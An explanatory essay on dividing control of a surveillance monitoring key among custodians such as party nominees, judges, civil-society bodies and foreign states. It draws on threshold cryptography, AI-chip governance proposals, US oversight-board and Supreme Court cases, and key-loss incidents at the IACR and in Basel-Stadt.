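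The League of Entropy publishes random numbers that anyone can verify, for uses such as lotteries. Its software, drand, uses threshold signing, and each signature yields the next number. drand's *Join us as a partner!* describes 15 independent organisations. According to drand, the threshold must be more than half of the machines, so if each organisation runs one machine, at least eight must take part in each signature. Eight that colluded could work out future numbers and bet on them, and the published results would look normal.

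New members first have to prove themselves on a test network. As of 2021, existing members voted on candidates every quarter, according to drand's *QRL joins The League of Entropy* (2021). The requirements on the partner page concern security, speed and resistance to attack. These are good criteria for choosing an operator, but eight operators could meet them even if the same court could order all eight to cooperate.

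As far as is publicly known, none of the three systems has had to withstand a government that openly tried to take control by compelling enough custodians. Tor came closest in December 2014, when it warned that someone might try to shut down the network by seizing directory authorities. The League and the root-zone officers have not had to judge contested requests, because the League's machines sign automatically and the officers check that a routine procedure goes as planned. Tor's operators do make judgement calls, but about suspicious relays. The three systems' experience is good evidence that custodians in many countries can keep a system running for years, but almost no evidence about whether they would refuse a government's demand.

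### An ally, a neutral state or a rival

The choice of foreign custodian affects what the other four can achieve. In this illustration, the governing-party nominee approves every request. The judge, the opposition nominee and the civil-society body each independently approve 80% of sound requests and 20% of bad ones.

| Foreign custodian | Bad requests that pass | Sound requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
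| Ally that always approves | 49% | 99% |
| Neutral state that judges like the other three | 18% | 97% |
| Rival that always refuses | 10% | 90% |

Replacing the compliant ally with the neutral state stops most of the bad requests and hardly any of the sound ones. Replacing the neutral state with the hostile one stops fewer additional bad requests than the first change did, and more sound ones. The exact figures depend on the invented percentages, but an ally that never refuses greatly weakens the safeguard because the ministry then needs only one more approval.

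Rivals are less likely to collude because they distrust each other, rarely have intelligence agreements, and could embarrass each other by revealing a secret deal. But the last row of the table optimistically assumes that a rival is consistent. It may refuse a sound request because the ministry's country needs it, for instance while terrorists are planning an attack there. Under a three-of-five rule, a rival cannot block the request alone, but it can if two other custodians also refuse because of honest doubts.

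The rival may also trade its consent for something unrelated, such as lighter sanctions. For requests it approves this way, the rival belongs in the first row with the ally. The ministry values the rival's approval most when the other custodians are refusing, so these requests are likely to be the bad ones.

A rival could even approve a bad request without getting anything in return. If its spies have already broken into the monitoring system, expanding the system gives them more to read. The rival may also welcome the damage to a competitor's reputation from spying on its own citizens.

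The file also poses a risk, because the ministry has to explain in it whom it cannot currently follow, and why, to justify adding phone-location data. A rival state's intelligence service would want that information however the state votes. Allies spy on each other too, but a rival has more use for the information. The ministry could send the foreign state a shorter version, but that would make the state's approval less informed. Otherwise, the ministry has to accept that anything in the file may leak.

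Neutral states avoid some of these problems, but neutrality in war does not guarantee independence from intelligence services. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, many of which valued its Swiss location. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence bought the company, hid their ownership from its customers, and rigged the machines, as the *Washington Post* and two European broadcasters revealed in 2020. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about this since 1993.

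A neutral state with little to gain from either the ministry or its enemies looks like the best place for a share of the monitoring key, preferably held by a court or data-protection authority. A rival state might be worth choosing if the designers feared collusion more than delay.

### AI chips that several states control

Some proposals for governing AI would give rival states this role on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests adding a "guarantee processor" to AI chips and sealing both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would enforce rules on the chip's use. It could, for example, block a very large training run that did not include standard safety tests.

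*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic plan in which a few major states or blocs can change the rules for chips only if all of them sign the new version. Each has its own complete signing key, but because all of them must sign, the plan works like an n-of-n threshold. To stop chip owners from staying on old rules, a version might expire after three months, and chips without a current version lock down.

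Expiry lets any signatory refuse to sign until the others meet its demands, when all their AI chips are about to stop. The danger is greatest if that state has found a way round the restrictions on its own chips, because it could then disable everyone else's and keep computing. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority extend the current version. With three signatories, two could then collude against the third by threatening to withhold the extension. If one signature were enough to extend it, a state could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie discuss technical ways to prevent such double signing but leave the details to further research.

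Aarne and Petrie also consider letting k of n votes change the rules. States could then agree to slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, or to force a leading country to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. They write that n − k votes are needed to block a change, but the correct number is n − k + 1, because with only n − k votes against it, the other k could still pass it.

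In the monitoring example, a refusal leaves surveillance as it is, which is usually the safer outcome. A veto over AI chips can instead block a new safety rule. If every signatory has to agree, the one most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be, and adding signatories tends to make the rules looser.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a simpler agreement, in which states verify each other's compliance but keep control of their own chips, would probably be more stable. If one state cheated, the others could respond at once. With jointly controlled rules, the honest states might remain locked into them while the cheating state got ahead. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make joint control unacceptable to many important states.

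Their most convincing use of rivalry is in building the hardware. Two hostile blocs would each make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor would then not work on its own. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. Neither bloc has to judge a request or read a confidential file, which removes two of the main problems with rival custodians. Either bloc could still disable the chips by making its own processor give wrong answers.

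States have not tried any of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a related idea, in which all parties to an agreement would have to sign before a large AI training run could start. It finds no prototype, and lists among the open questions who should choose the signatories and what should happen if one does not respond.

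## Rival parties, courts and civil-society bodies as custodians

A foreign custodian may be beyond the government's reach, but it has little reason to care about the people the ministry monitors. The opposition nominee, the judge and the civil-society body have more reason to care, since a wider system could monitor them too. But they are subject to the government that wants the wider system, so it has more ways to pressure them.

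### Rival parties

The argument for an opposition nominee assumes that the opposition gains by exposing a government's abuses, that the nominee is free to expose them or at least to refuse to cooperate, and that the government cannot replace the nominee with someone friendlier.

Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes gave a well-known academic defence of the first premise in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, a 2006 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. They argued that politicians are usually more loyal to their party than to their branch. Congress therefore resists a president from the other party, and much of the resistance disappears when one party controls both, although the Constitution is the same. They were disputing the conventional view, described in NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, that the US Constitution prevents abuse by dividing power among branches that check one another.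 In a 2007 lecture summarised in NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*, Pildes called competition between parties the central dynamic of government.

If they are right, a designer who gives one share to a minister and another to a parliamentary committee may have given both to the same party. The five-custodian scheme avoids this by naming the opposition as a custodian.

The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) argues that members of Congress should defend its powers against any president, and that the system has broken down if they do so only against presidents of the other party. This matters for custodians because a party's nominee who refuses every request out of rivalry may approve every request once their own party takes office.

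If two main parties each choose one nominee, an election can only swap which nominee comes from the government's side and which from the opposition's. Where several parties compete, the opposition party may join the governing coalition, giving the ministry two friendly nominees. In an abstract posted on the Election Law Blog, Stephen Gardbaum argues that the party effect holds under every form of government but depends on the voting system, which shapes the parties. The law that sets up the scheme should therefore let the parties outside government choose a new nominee whenever the coalition changes.

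Rivals also often agree about surveillance. Section 702 allows American agencies to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners, and can search for them later. On 29 April 2026 the House of Representatives voted 235 to 191 to renew the law for three years, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool* (2026). Twenty-two Republicans opposed the bill, and it would have failed if the 42 Democrats who supported it had voted against it.

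The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, and the law lapsed in June (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). Existing court orders let the collection continue until March 2027.

In November the Democrats won control of the next Congress, which the administration expected to set stricter rules on searches for Americans' messages. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the Democrat who will lead the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to "get this thing done" before his party took over. Three of President Trump's senior officials made the same request.

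Himes may sincerely think the programme protects the country, so bribery isn't needed to explain his position. But an opposition nominee with his views would often agree with the ministry. Party leaders who expect to govern soon also have a reason to choose such a nominee, because they would inherit the monitoring system.

Fear of blame makes approval even more attractive. If the opposition nominee refuses a request and a bomb goes off a month later, the governing party will blame the refusal, whether or not the wider system would have helped. But if the nominee approves and officials misuse the system, the government takes most of the blame.

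The opposition can win votes by exposing an abuse only if the law lets it speak. If the file on a request and the custodians' votes are secret, the public never learns that the opposition's nominee refused. Publishing each custodian's vote, with a short summary of the request, would restore some of the incentive to refuse.

### The dismissal of three Democrats

The third premise failed at the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programmes. Congress had tried to stop any one party from controlling the board, even though it can only advise and report and cannot block anything.

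Congress created the board in 2004 within the President's office, and its members served at the President's pleasure. One of them, Lanny Davis, resigned in 2007 after the White House edited the board's first report to Congress. The *Washington Post* reported more than 200 revisions. Congress responded by making the board an independent agency with six-year terms, and it barred any party from holding more than three of the five seats. It removed the clause about serving at the President's pleasure but did not add one forbidding dismissal without cause.

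On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed the board's three Democrats and asked them, without giving a reason, to resign within two days. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, whom Trump had nominated in his first term, did not resign, and on 27 January they found they were locked out of their email accounts. The official then wrote that their positions had ended four days earlier. When LeBlanc asked for a copy of the President's order, the official answered, "This email serves as the Presidential action".

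The White House also dismissed the third Democrat, chair Sharon Bradford Franklin, whose term had only days left. This left Beth Williams, the only Republican, as the sole member of a board that needs a quorum of three for much of its work.

LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in their favour. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), he accepted that the statute does not expressly protect members from dismissal but inferred such protection from the board's structure and function. He wrote that unrestricted power to dismiss members would leave them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

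Six weeks later, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three D.C. Circuit judges suspended the trial judge's order. They said that Congress must clearly state any limit on the President's power to remove officials, and that courts infer a limit only for bodies that decide cases, which the board does not do.

The appeal was then on hold pending a Supreme Court ruling on a similar firing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. It was still before the appeals court in November 2026. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* that the two men's lawyer relied on changes Congress made in 2007.

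Meanwhile the board carried on with one member. In April 2026, shortly before Congress had to decide on Section 702, the board's staff published a report that largely praised the programme and warned that the FBI might be searching for Americans' messages too rarely. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quoted critics who said this was no longer a real board report. The Cato Institute (2026) called it a solo publication by Williams. A spokesperson answered that the staff had followed rules a full board adopted in October 2024. A supporter of the programme wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) that the findings made a strong case for renewal.

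The report may be right about the programme's value. But the President had removed the members most likely to disagree, and the board's name still gave the findings weight in Congress.

If the rule for using the monitoring key always requires three approvals, dismissing a custodian only leaves the ministry with fewer custodians to ask. Dismissal helps the ministry if it can fill the seat with someone friendlier, or if the rule requires only a majority of the custodians still in office. The law should therefore fix the number of approvals and keep the government out of choosing replacements.

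An earlier disagreement on the board suggests that members' views on privacy explain their resistance better than party rivalry does. In 2023, under President Biden, the three Democrats recommended requiring court approval for searches for Americans' messages, and the two Republicans dissented. The members who wanted to restrain the government belonged to the President's own party. A nominee's record on surveillance may therefore matter more than party membership.

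### The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling

The case that had held up the appeal, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Since 1914 Congress had allowed presidents to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935 but overturned that ruling by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, as Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported.

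Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who use the President's power answer to the public through him, so he must be able to dismiss them. This is a serious argument against custodians in general, because an unelected body that blocks an elected government may answer to nobody. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the ruling turned the President's duty to carry out the laws into a licence to defy them.

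The ruling affects more than the FTC, since more than two dozen agencies have similar protections, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. The ruling also undermines rules that divide seats between the parties, because a president can now dismiss commissioners from the other party without giving a reason. On the same day, the Court allowed Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, to stay in office while her case continued. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) interprets that decision as upholding the Federal Reserve's protections because of its distinct history.

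In the Court's view, an agency exercises executive power when it enforces the law against private parties. The privacy board only advises, so Congress could perhaps still protect its members from dismissal with a clear clause. But a custodian who decides whether the state may monitor more people has real power, and an American president would probably claim the right to dismiss any such custodian within the executive branch.

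Giving the share to members of Congress might also fail. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions about Washington's airports. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require supermajority votes on commissions, so that at least one member from the minority party must agree. The president could still choose which member of that party to appoint, subject to the Senate's consent.

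In the United States, federal judges now look like the safest people in government to hold a share of the key, because the President cannot dismiss them. Some other countries' constitutions protect oversight bodies much better than the US Constitution does.

### Courts

A judge is a good custodian if the government cannot punish the judge for refusing a request, if the judge's duty to the law leads them to refuse bad requests, and if they know the relevant facts.

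The first condition is the easiest to meet. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears government applications to monitor people for intelligence purposes. The Chief Justice chooses its eleven judges from the ordinary federal courts, where they hold office for life.

Britain relies on judicial commissioners, serving or retired senior judges who must approve many of the warrants that ministers issue. The Prime Minister appoints them for renewable three-year terms, and removing one early generally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament. But a Secretary of State decides what staff and offices they need, and the Home Secretary signs many of the warrants they review. Longer terms without reappointment and a budget set by Parliament would remove these ties.

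A judge's duty to the law protects people only as far as the law does. Under Section 702, the American court reviews once a year the categories of intelligence the government wants and the procedures for collecting and searching it. The court does not approve individual targets, so a judge has no chance to reject one as unjustified. British commissioners review whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate, but they apply the principles courts use to review a minister's decision and do not decide the matter afresh. If the governing party persuades parliament to loosen the legal test for wider monitoring, the judge may have to approve requests the old law would have ruled out, even without pressure from the ministry.

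The judge's knowledge of the facts is the weakest point. Nobody argues for the target at most of these hearings, so the judge depends on officials to disclose facts that hurt their own case. Canadian officials exploited this by hiding their requests to allied agencies. In the United States, the Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, contained 17 significant errors and omissions. A different judge had approved each application. A fifth judge would probably have done the same, since the FBI supplied the facts each time.

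Congress now requires outside advisers to assist the court in every yearly Section 702 proceeding, according to a 2026 staff report by the PCLOB. An adviser can contest the government's reading of the law but cannot easily spot a practice that officials have failed to record.

*Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a Homeland Security News Wire article critical of the programme, describes such a practice. It cites press reports of an undisclosed ruling in which the court criticised the government for using filter tools to search for Americans' messages without logging the searches. The court evidently learned of this eventually, which counts in its favour. Yet a judge moved to renew the programme for another year despite failures to follow its rules, according to *Intelligence Court Finds Failures to Follow FISA Rules* (2026), a press release from Demand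 Progress, which campaigns against warrantless searches.

A judge who refused would have put the whole programme at risk, including the parts that worked. The ministry could put the judge in the same position by combining nine sensible changes and one that isn't in a single request. Each change should need its own approval, so that the judge can refuse one without blocking the rest.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

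Critics call the American surveillance court a rubber stamp because it refuses so few applications. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court rejected 21 applications in roughly 40 years, then rejected 26 in full and 50 in part in 2017.

The jump may come partly from how officials count. The Department of Justice counts final applications, while the courts' administrators count proposed ones. The government has to show the court a proposed application first, so officials can withdraw or rewrite it if the judge objects. The department doesn't count proposals that officials withdraw at this stage, even when they do so because the judge objected.

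The 2025 report of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, like earlier ones, also gives the number of orders that the court modified. Modifications are probably a better sign of the court's resistance than refusals, although they can range from a corrected date to a major restriction.

In Britain, the commissioners' annual reports also show very few refusals. Officials there can likewise change a warrant after a commissioner asks questions.

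A strict court and a lenient one can have the same approval rate. Suppose officials draft 1,000 applications, of which 200 are weak. If the judge is strict, the officials might drop 190 of the weak ones and file the other 810. The judge refuses the ten remaining weak ones and approves 98.8% of the filings. If the judge is lenient, the officials might file all 1,000. The judge refuses 12 weak ones, so the approval rate is again 98.8%, but the lenient judge has approved 188 weak applications and the strict judge none.

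An approval rate also gives every approval equal weight. The collection that the court authorises each year under Section 702 covers nearly 350,000 targets, yet one approval may count the same as a warrant for a single suspect. In the monitoring example, if the judge refused nine small requests and approved one that covered the whole country, the 10% approval rate would make the judge look very strict.

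Figures on how officials use their powers seem more informative, but they depend on the officials' own records. The FBI reported more than 57,000 searches for Americans' information in Section 702 data in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. If critics are right about the unlogged searches, these totals are incomplete.

Neither a high approval rate nor a few refusals can therefore show how strict a judge is. Investigators learn more by checking approved applications against the files behind them. In 2020 the inspector general did this for 25 FBI applications, using files the judges could not see, and reported apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of them. The Justice Department later told the court that almost all of these problems were immaterial.

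### Civil-society bodies

A body that exists to defend privacy would betray its purpose by approving an unjustified request, and it might lose supporters. The risk of losing them restrains the body only if they can see what it does. The body must also be independent of the government and able to understand the file.

American privacy groups have kept to their purpose under some pressure. In November 2026, while Himes was asking Republicans to renew Section 702, 80 civil rights groups urged Democratic leaders to prioritize limits on surveillance. More than two dozen groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also opposed attaching a renewal to a must-pass year-end bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. Leaders of both parties wanted renewal, and an opposition nominee might be least useful when the parties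 agree in this way.

An open letter is a fairly easy test, because it pleases the groups' funders. Refusing a secret request while a minister warns of an attack would be much harder. The opposite risk is that a group that opposes every expansion of surveillance will refuse sound requests along with bad ones.

If a ministry could choose the civil-society body, it would choose one less likely to oppose monitoring. Some charities work closely with the police, and a victims' group might sincerely want more monitoring. The law could prevent this by naming the body, or by letting a fixed list of privacy organisations elect it.

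Secrecy weakens the supporters' influence, because they cannot object to an approval they never hear about. The body must also be allowed to read the file, which may require security clearances that the government grants and can revoke. In March 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. A judge restored it in December, but the government appealed, as Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* explains.

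Trump also issued orders threatening the security clearances and government contracts of several law firms that had opposed him or worked for his opponents. At the appeal hearing, a judge asked whether a future Democratic president could revoke the clearance of any lawyer who represented a Republican. The government's lawyer agreed that courts could not review such a decision, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*.

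Zaid and the law firms were not custodians, but a government could take away a custodian's clearance in the same way. A civil-society body that loses its clearance can no longer judge requests, and one that fears losing it may start to approve them. If the opposition nominee's advisers also need clearances, the official who controls clearances has influence over two custodians. An independent court should decide whether a custodian may read the file.

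Governments can also use grants to exert pressure, as the Gujarat audits suggest. Private funding is little better if the donor sells monitoring equipment. Whoever pays, a small body needs enough money for a lawyer and a technical expert.

### ISRG and the second server

The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) is a Californian non-profit best known for Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates that secure websites. It has also run one of the two servers in systems that collect statistics without revealing any one person's answer to either server.

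Suppose three browsers report whether their users bought something after seeing an advert, and the answers are 1, 0 and 1. Each browser splits its answer into two numbers that add up to it modulo 11, choosing the first at random. The pairs might be 4 and 8, 9 and 2, and 6 and 6. The first server receives 4, 9 and 6, which add up to 19, or 8 modulo 11. The second receives 8, 2 and 6, which add up to 16, or 5 modulo 11. The servers then exchange only these totals. Adding 8 and 5 gives 13, or 2 modulo 11, which is the correct number of buyers.

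Neither server can work out an answer from the numbers it receives, but if the two operators pool the numbers they received from each browser, they can read every answer. Both must take part to produce a total, so either can stop the system by refusing. Real systems also make each browser prove that its hidden answer is permitted, so that nobody can report a million purchases.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested this kind of advertising measurement in 2024, running one server while ISRG ran the other. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ISRG and the National Cancer Institute, a US government body, had similarly shared the work of producing statistics from phone apps that warned people about exposure to the virus.

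ISRG has a strong reason to be honest, because a leak could destroy the trust its certificate business depends on. Its independence from Mozilla is less clear. Mozilla helped found ISRG and has sponsored it. Both are American organisations, so a US court could order both to hand over what they hold. None of this suggests that they colluded, but the arrangement would fail the tests for payment and jurisdiction in earlier sections.

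ISRG's job was also much easier than judging requests. Its software could check fixed rules, such as whether a total covered enough people, and ISRG did not have to decide whether Mozilla should collect the statistics at all. In September 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to the country's data protection authority that Mozilla had switched the feature on without asking users. ISRG could not have settled that complaint by running its server honestly. The civil-society custodian of the monitoring key would face questions of this kind in every request, so it needs people who can argue about law and necessity as well as engineers who can run a server.

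### The three kinds compared

| Custodian | Incentive to refuse | Main route of capture | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition nominee | Votes to gain from exposing an abuse, if the law allows publicity | The government dismisses or replaces the nominee, or party leaders choose one who agrees with the ministry | Approves because the party wants the power for itself or fears blame after an attack |
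| Judge | A duty to the law and secure tenure | The ministry controls the facts, and parliament can loosen the legal test | Approves a request that looks lawful because officials left out a fact |
| Civil-society body | Its mission, and supporters who may leave | The government controls grants, clearances or the choice of body | Misses a flaw for lack of staff, or gives in to a threat its supporters cannot see |

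## Access rules, refusal and lost keys

The ministry can guess which three custodians are most likely to approve its request. The governing-party nominee approves anyway, the foreign state may be an ally, and the judge can miss whatever officials leave out of the file. Under a plain threshold, any three custodians can use the key, including these three. But an access rule, which specifies which groups of custodians may use the key, can require particular kinds of custodian as well as a minimum number.

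### Rules that require particular custodians

*How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) gives the example of a treaty under which two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team must agree before a controlled action can be taken. Extra members of one team cannot make up for a missing member of the other. Simmons called such rules compartmented.

Nested sharing, which splits a key and then splits the pieces again, can enforce this rule. Suppose the key is 7 and the arithmetic is modulo 11, as in the toy scheme. The dealer picks a random number, say 4, and subtracts it from the key to get 3. He then shares the 4 among the Russians and the 3 among the Americans, using one of Shamir's lines for each team, so that any two members can recover their team's number. Two Russians and two Americans can add 4 and 3 to get the key. If all the Russians pool their shares, they learn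 only the 4, and every possible key remains equally likely.

Simmons also described multilevel rules, such as one that lets either two vice presidents or three senior tellers open a bank vault. The bank could run a separate scheme for each rank, but then one vice president and two tellers could not open the vault together, which he thought would probably be unacceptable. Shamir's approach avoids this by giving senior people more shares. If each vice president has three shares, each teller has two and the vault needs six, all three groups can open it. Simmons preferred schemes in which senior people do not have to guard more secret data than junior ones.

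Giving some custodians extra shares cannot produce every access rule. Benaloh and Leichter's *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* gives the example of a secret that A and B can recover together, or C and D together, but no other pair can. For the monitoring key, this might mean that either the two party nominees or the judge and the civil-society body could approve a request. If the threshold is t shares, each of these pairs needs at least t, so the four custodians hold at least 2t in total. The governing-party nominee and the judge, together with the opposition nominee and the civil-society body, form two different pairs that also hold at least 2t in total. At least one of these pairs must therefore hold t or more shares and can use the key, which the rule forbids.

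Benaloh and Leichter's general method works for this rule and any other that can be written with "and" and "or". The dealer splits the number into random parts that add up to it at each "and", and gives both sides the same number at each "or". With a key of 7, the party nominees might get 4 and 3, while the judge and the civil-society body might each get 9, because 9 and 9 add up to 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The governing-party nominee and the judge would together have 4 and 9, which reveal nothing about the key.

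Some access rules require custodians to hold several numbers each. In *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons credits Benaloh with showing that certain rules cannot work if each person holds only one key-sized share, and mentions Brickell's research into which rules can. A few extra numbers hardly matter when there are only five custodians.

The monitoring software could also work without shares by storing a public key for each custodian and checking whether the signatures on an order satisfy the rule. This would record who approved the order, which many threshold signatures do not. But the rule would be only as safe as the software that checks it, and a key that decrypts data would still need to be shared among the custodians.

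### Three rules for the monitoring key

The five custodians are the governing-party nominee (G), the opposition nominee (O), the judge (J), the civil-society body (C) and the foreign state (F). If any three may approve use of the key, there are ten minimal authorised coalitions, meaning groups that can use the key but could not if they lost any member: GOJ, GOC, GOF, GJC, GJF, GCF, OJC, OJF, OCF and JCF.

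GJF is the coalition that an executive might most easily win over. If the law still required three approvals but at least one had to come from O or C, GJF could no longer approve, while the other nine groups of three still could. The change would also let O and C block approval by refusing together, since only G, J and F would be left. If any other pair refused, the remaining three custodians could still approve.

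Giving some custodians extra shares is enough to implement this rule. If O and C get three shares each, the others get two each and the threshold is seven, then G, J and F have only six together, and so do O and C. Any other three custodians have at least seven.

A stricter rule requires both O and J, plus either C or F. It has two minimal authorised coalitions, OJC and OJF. The dealer can split the key 7 into 4 for O, 9 for J and 5 each for C and F. Either O or J can now block any request alone, and C and F can block one together. G has no share and no influence, which may be reasonable because the governing party already controls the ministry that makes the request.

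The table compares the rules using the same invented figures as the earlier comparison of foreign custodians. Custodians who judge for themselves approve 20% of bad requests and 80% of sound ones. In the last row, each custodian is unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| | Any three | Three, including O or C | O and J, plus C or F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal authorised coalitions | 10 | 9 | 2 |
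| Smallest blocking coalitions | Any three custodians | O with C | O alone, or J alone |
| Bad requests that pass if G and F always approve | 49% | 36% | 4% |
| Bad requests that pass if G, J and F always approve | 100% | 36% | 20% |
| Sound requests that pass if G and F always approve | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Chance that absences make the key unusable | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% |

Requiring approval from O or C has very little downside and makes the most difference when the ministry has won over the judge. Oddly, though, it also makes the judge's vote irrelevant once G and F have approved, because the request then passes if O or C agrees and fails if both refuse.

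The requirement also does nothing about the nine remaining coalitions. One of them is GOF, which the ministry could count on if the foreign state were an ally and the leaders of both parties wanted more surveillance. Under the stricter rule, the ministry would still have to persuade the judge, but that rule blocks more than a third of sound requests, and one missing custodian could make the key unusable.

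### Refusing in order to bargain

A custodian whose consent is required can demand concessions in return for it. Under the stricter rule, the opposition nominee could refuse to add phone-location data unless the government dropped an unrelated tax bill. The nominee could demand any concession that the government valued less than the wider system. Under the any-three rule, such demands would achieve little, because the ministry could ask the judge and the civil-society body instead.

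A custodian who can be replaced is also cheaper to bribe. If the opposition nominee wants too much for a dishonest approval, the ministry can make an offer to someone else. The rules that protect the ministry from extortion also help it buy approvals, so the designers have to decide which danger worries them more.

It seems safer to require a custodian to publish a short reason for refusing, and to let the ministry submit a corrected request, than to let a court order the custodian to approve when its refusal is unreasonable. A court that could give this order to three custodians would be their common superior. A custodian can invent a respectable reason, but if it raises a new objection each time the ministry meets the last one, the public can see the pattern.

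Deadlock is easier to tolerate here than in many other schemes because the existing monitoring system keeps running, so silence should count as refusal. If silence counted as approval after a deadline, the ministry could obtain approval by sending the custodians more files than they could read, and an attacker could obtain it by cutting off their communications.

Refusal is a good default only for orders that expand the system. If orders that narrow it also needed three approvals, the same deadlock could keep an abuse going for years. An order to stop some form of monitoring should therefore need only one or two approvals, or none if the ministry itself wants to stop.

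Prolonged deadlock over sound requests will also tempt a government to ask an ally for the data or to persuade parliament to abolish the custodians. A very strict rule could therefore provide less protection over ten years than a moderate one that governments will accept.

### How cryptographers lost an election

A custodian can also block a key by accident. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for encryption researchers, could not read the results of its election.

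The association's members voted online from 17 October to 16 November to fill seven posts, using Helios, a system that encrypts every ballot. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decryption required all three. Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* quotes the association's explanation that this rule prevented any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes. But one trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his private key, so nobody could recover the result. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

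Heise's *WTF* observed that these cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Under their rule, three trustees would have to collude to misuse the key, but any one of them could block its use, either by refusing or by accidentally losing a file.

The association declared the election void and held it again from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll. It changed the rule so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the results, and promised clearer written procedures for handling keys. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

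The new rule allows for one lost share, but it gives up the protection described in the statement because two trustees can now collude. That seems a sensible trade-off for a learned society, where a second failed election would be embarrassing and few people would bribe two trustees to learn how somebody voted.

The choice of trustees is harder to defend as a model for other schemes. Board minutes for October 2025 list all three original trustees on the board's roll (IACR, 2025). Earlier minutes record that the President was setting up the election committee, whose members served as the trustees (IACR, 2025). That President was Abdalla, and the election page lists his post among those up for election (IACR, 2025). There is no suggestion that anyone behaved improperly. But if the interior minister appointed the custodians of the monitoring key and then took over a vacant share, the ministry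 would gain a vote because of someone else's mistake.

### Three copies that failed together

The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt lost a key in March 2026, even though it had backup copies. It could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes in a federal referendum and had to leave them out of the count. The voters lived abroad or had disabilities, according to SRF's *E-Voting-Panne*. The canton suspended electronic voting until the end of the year, although it had planned to offer it to 30% of voters that summer.

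In the Canton of Neuchâtel's *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026), officials from five other cantons described the safeguards. Decryption requires two passwords, one held by the officials who run the vote and the other by an electoral commission that supervises it. Each password is 50 random characters long, so that nobody can memorise both. Each group keeps its password on three PIN-protected USB sticks, and entering ten wrong PINs destroys the data on a stick.

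Officials in Basel could no longer access their password. A government spokesperson said they had tried three sticks with the correct code and none had worked. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), by a security researcher who had looked for flaws in the voting system, argued that three such sticks would not fail together by chance. Based on how the sticks work, the researcher thought it more likely that someone with access to them had deliberately entered wrong PINs. Another expert told Swissinfo that the staff might have overlooked an expiry date. Prosecutors opened a case on suspicion of electoral fraud. In June the other cantons were still waiting for the results of an external investigation.

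Keeping three copies protects against one bad stick, but much less against a person, a fire or a faulty procedure that can affect all three. The cantons decided to store the officials' password on an encrypted offline computer as well, which they keep in a safe that the same officials are responsible for. This extra copy would help if the sticks failed for technical reasons, but it might not help against a saboteur who could open the safe.

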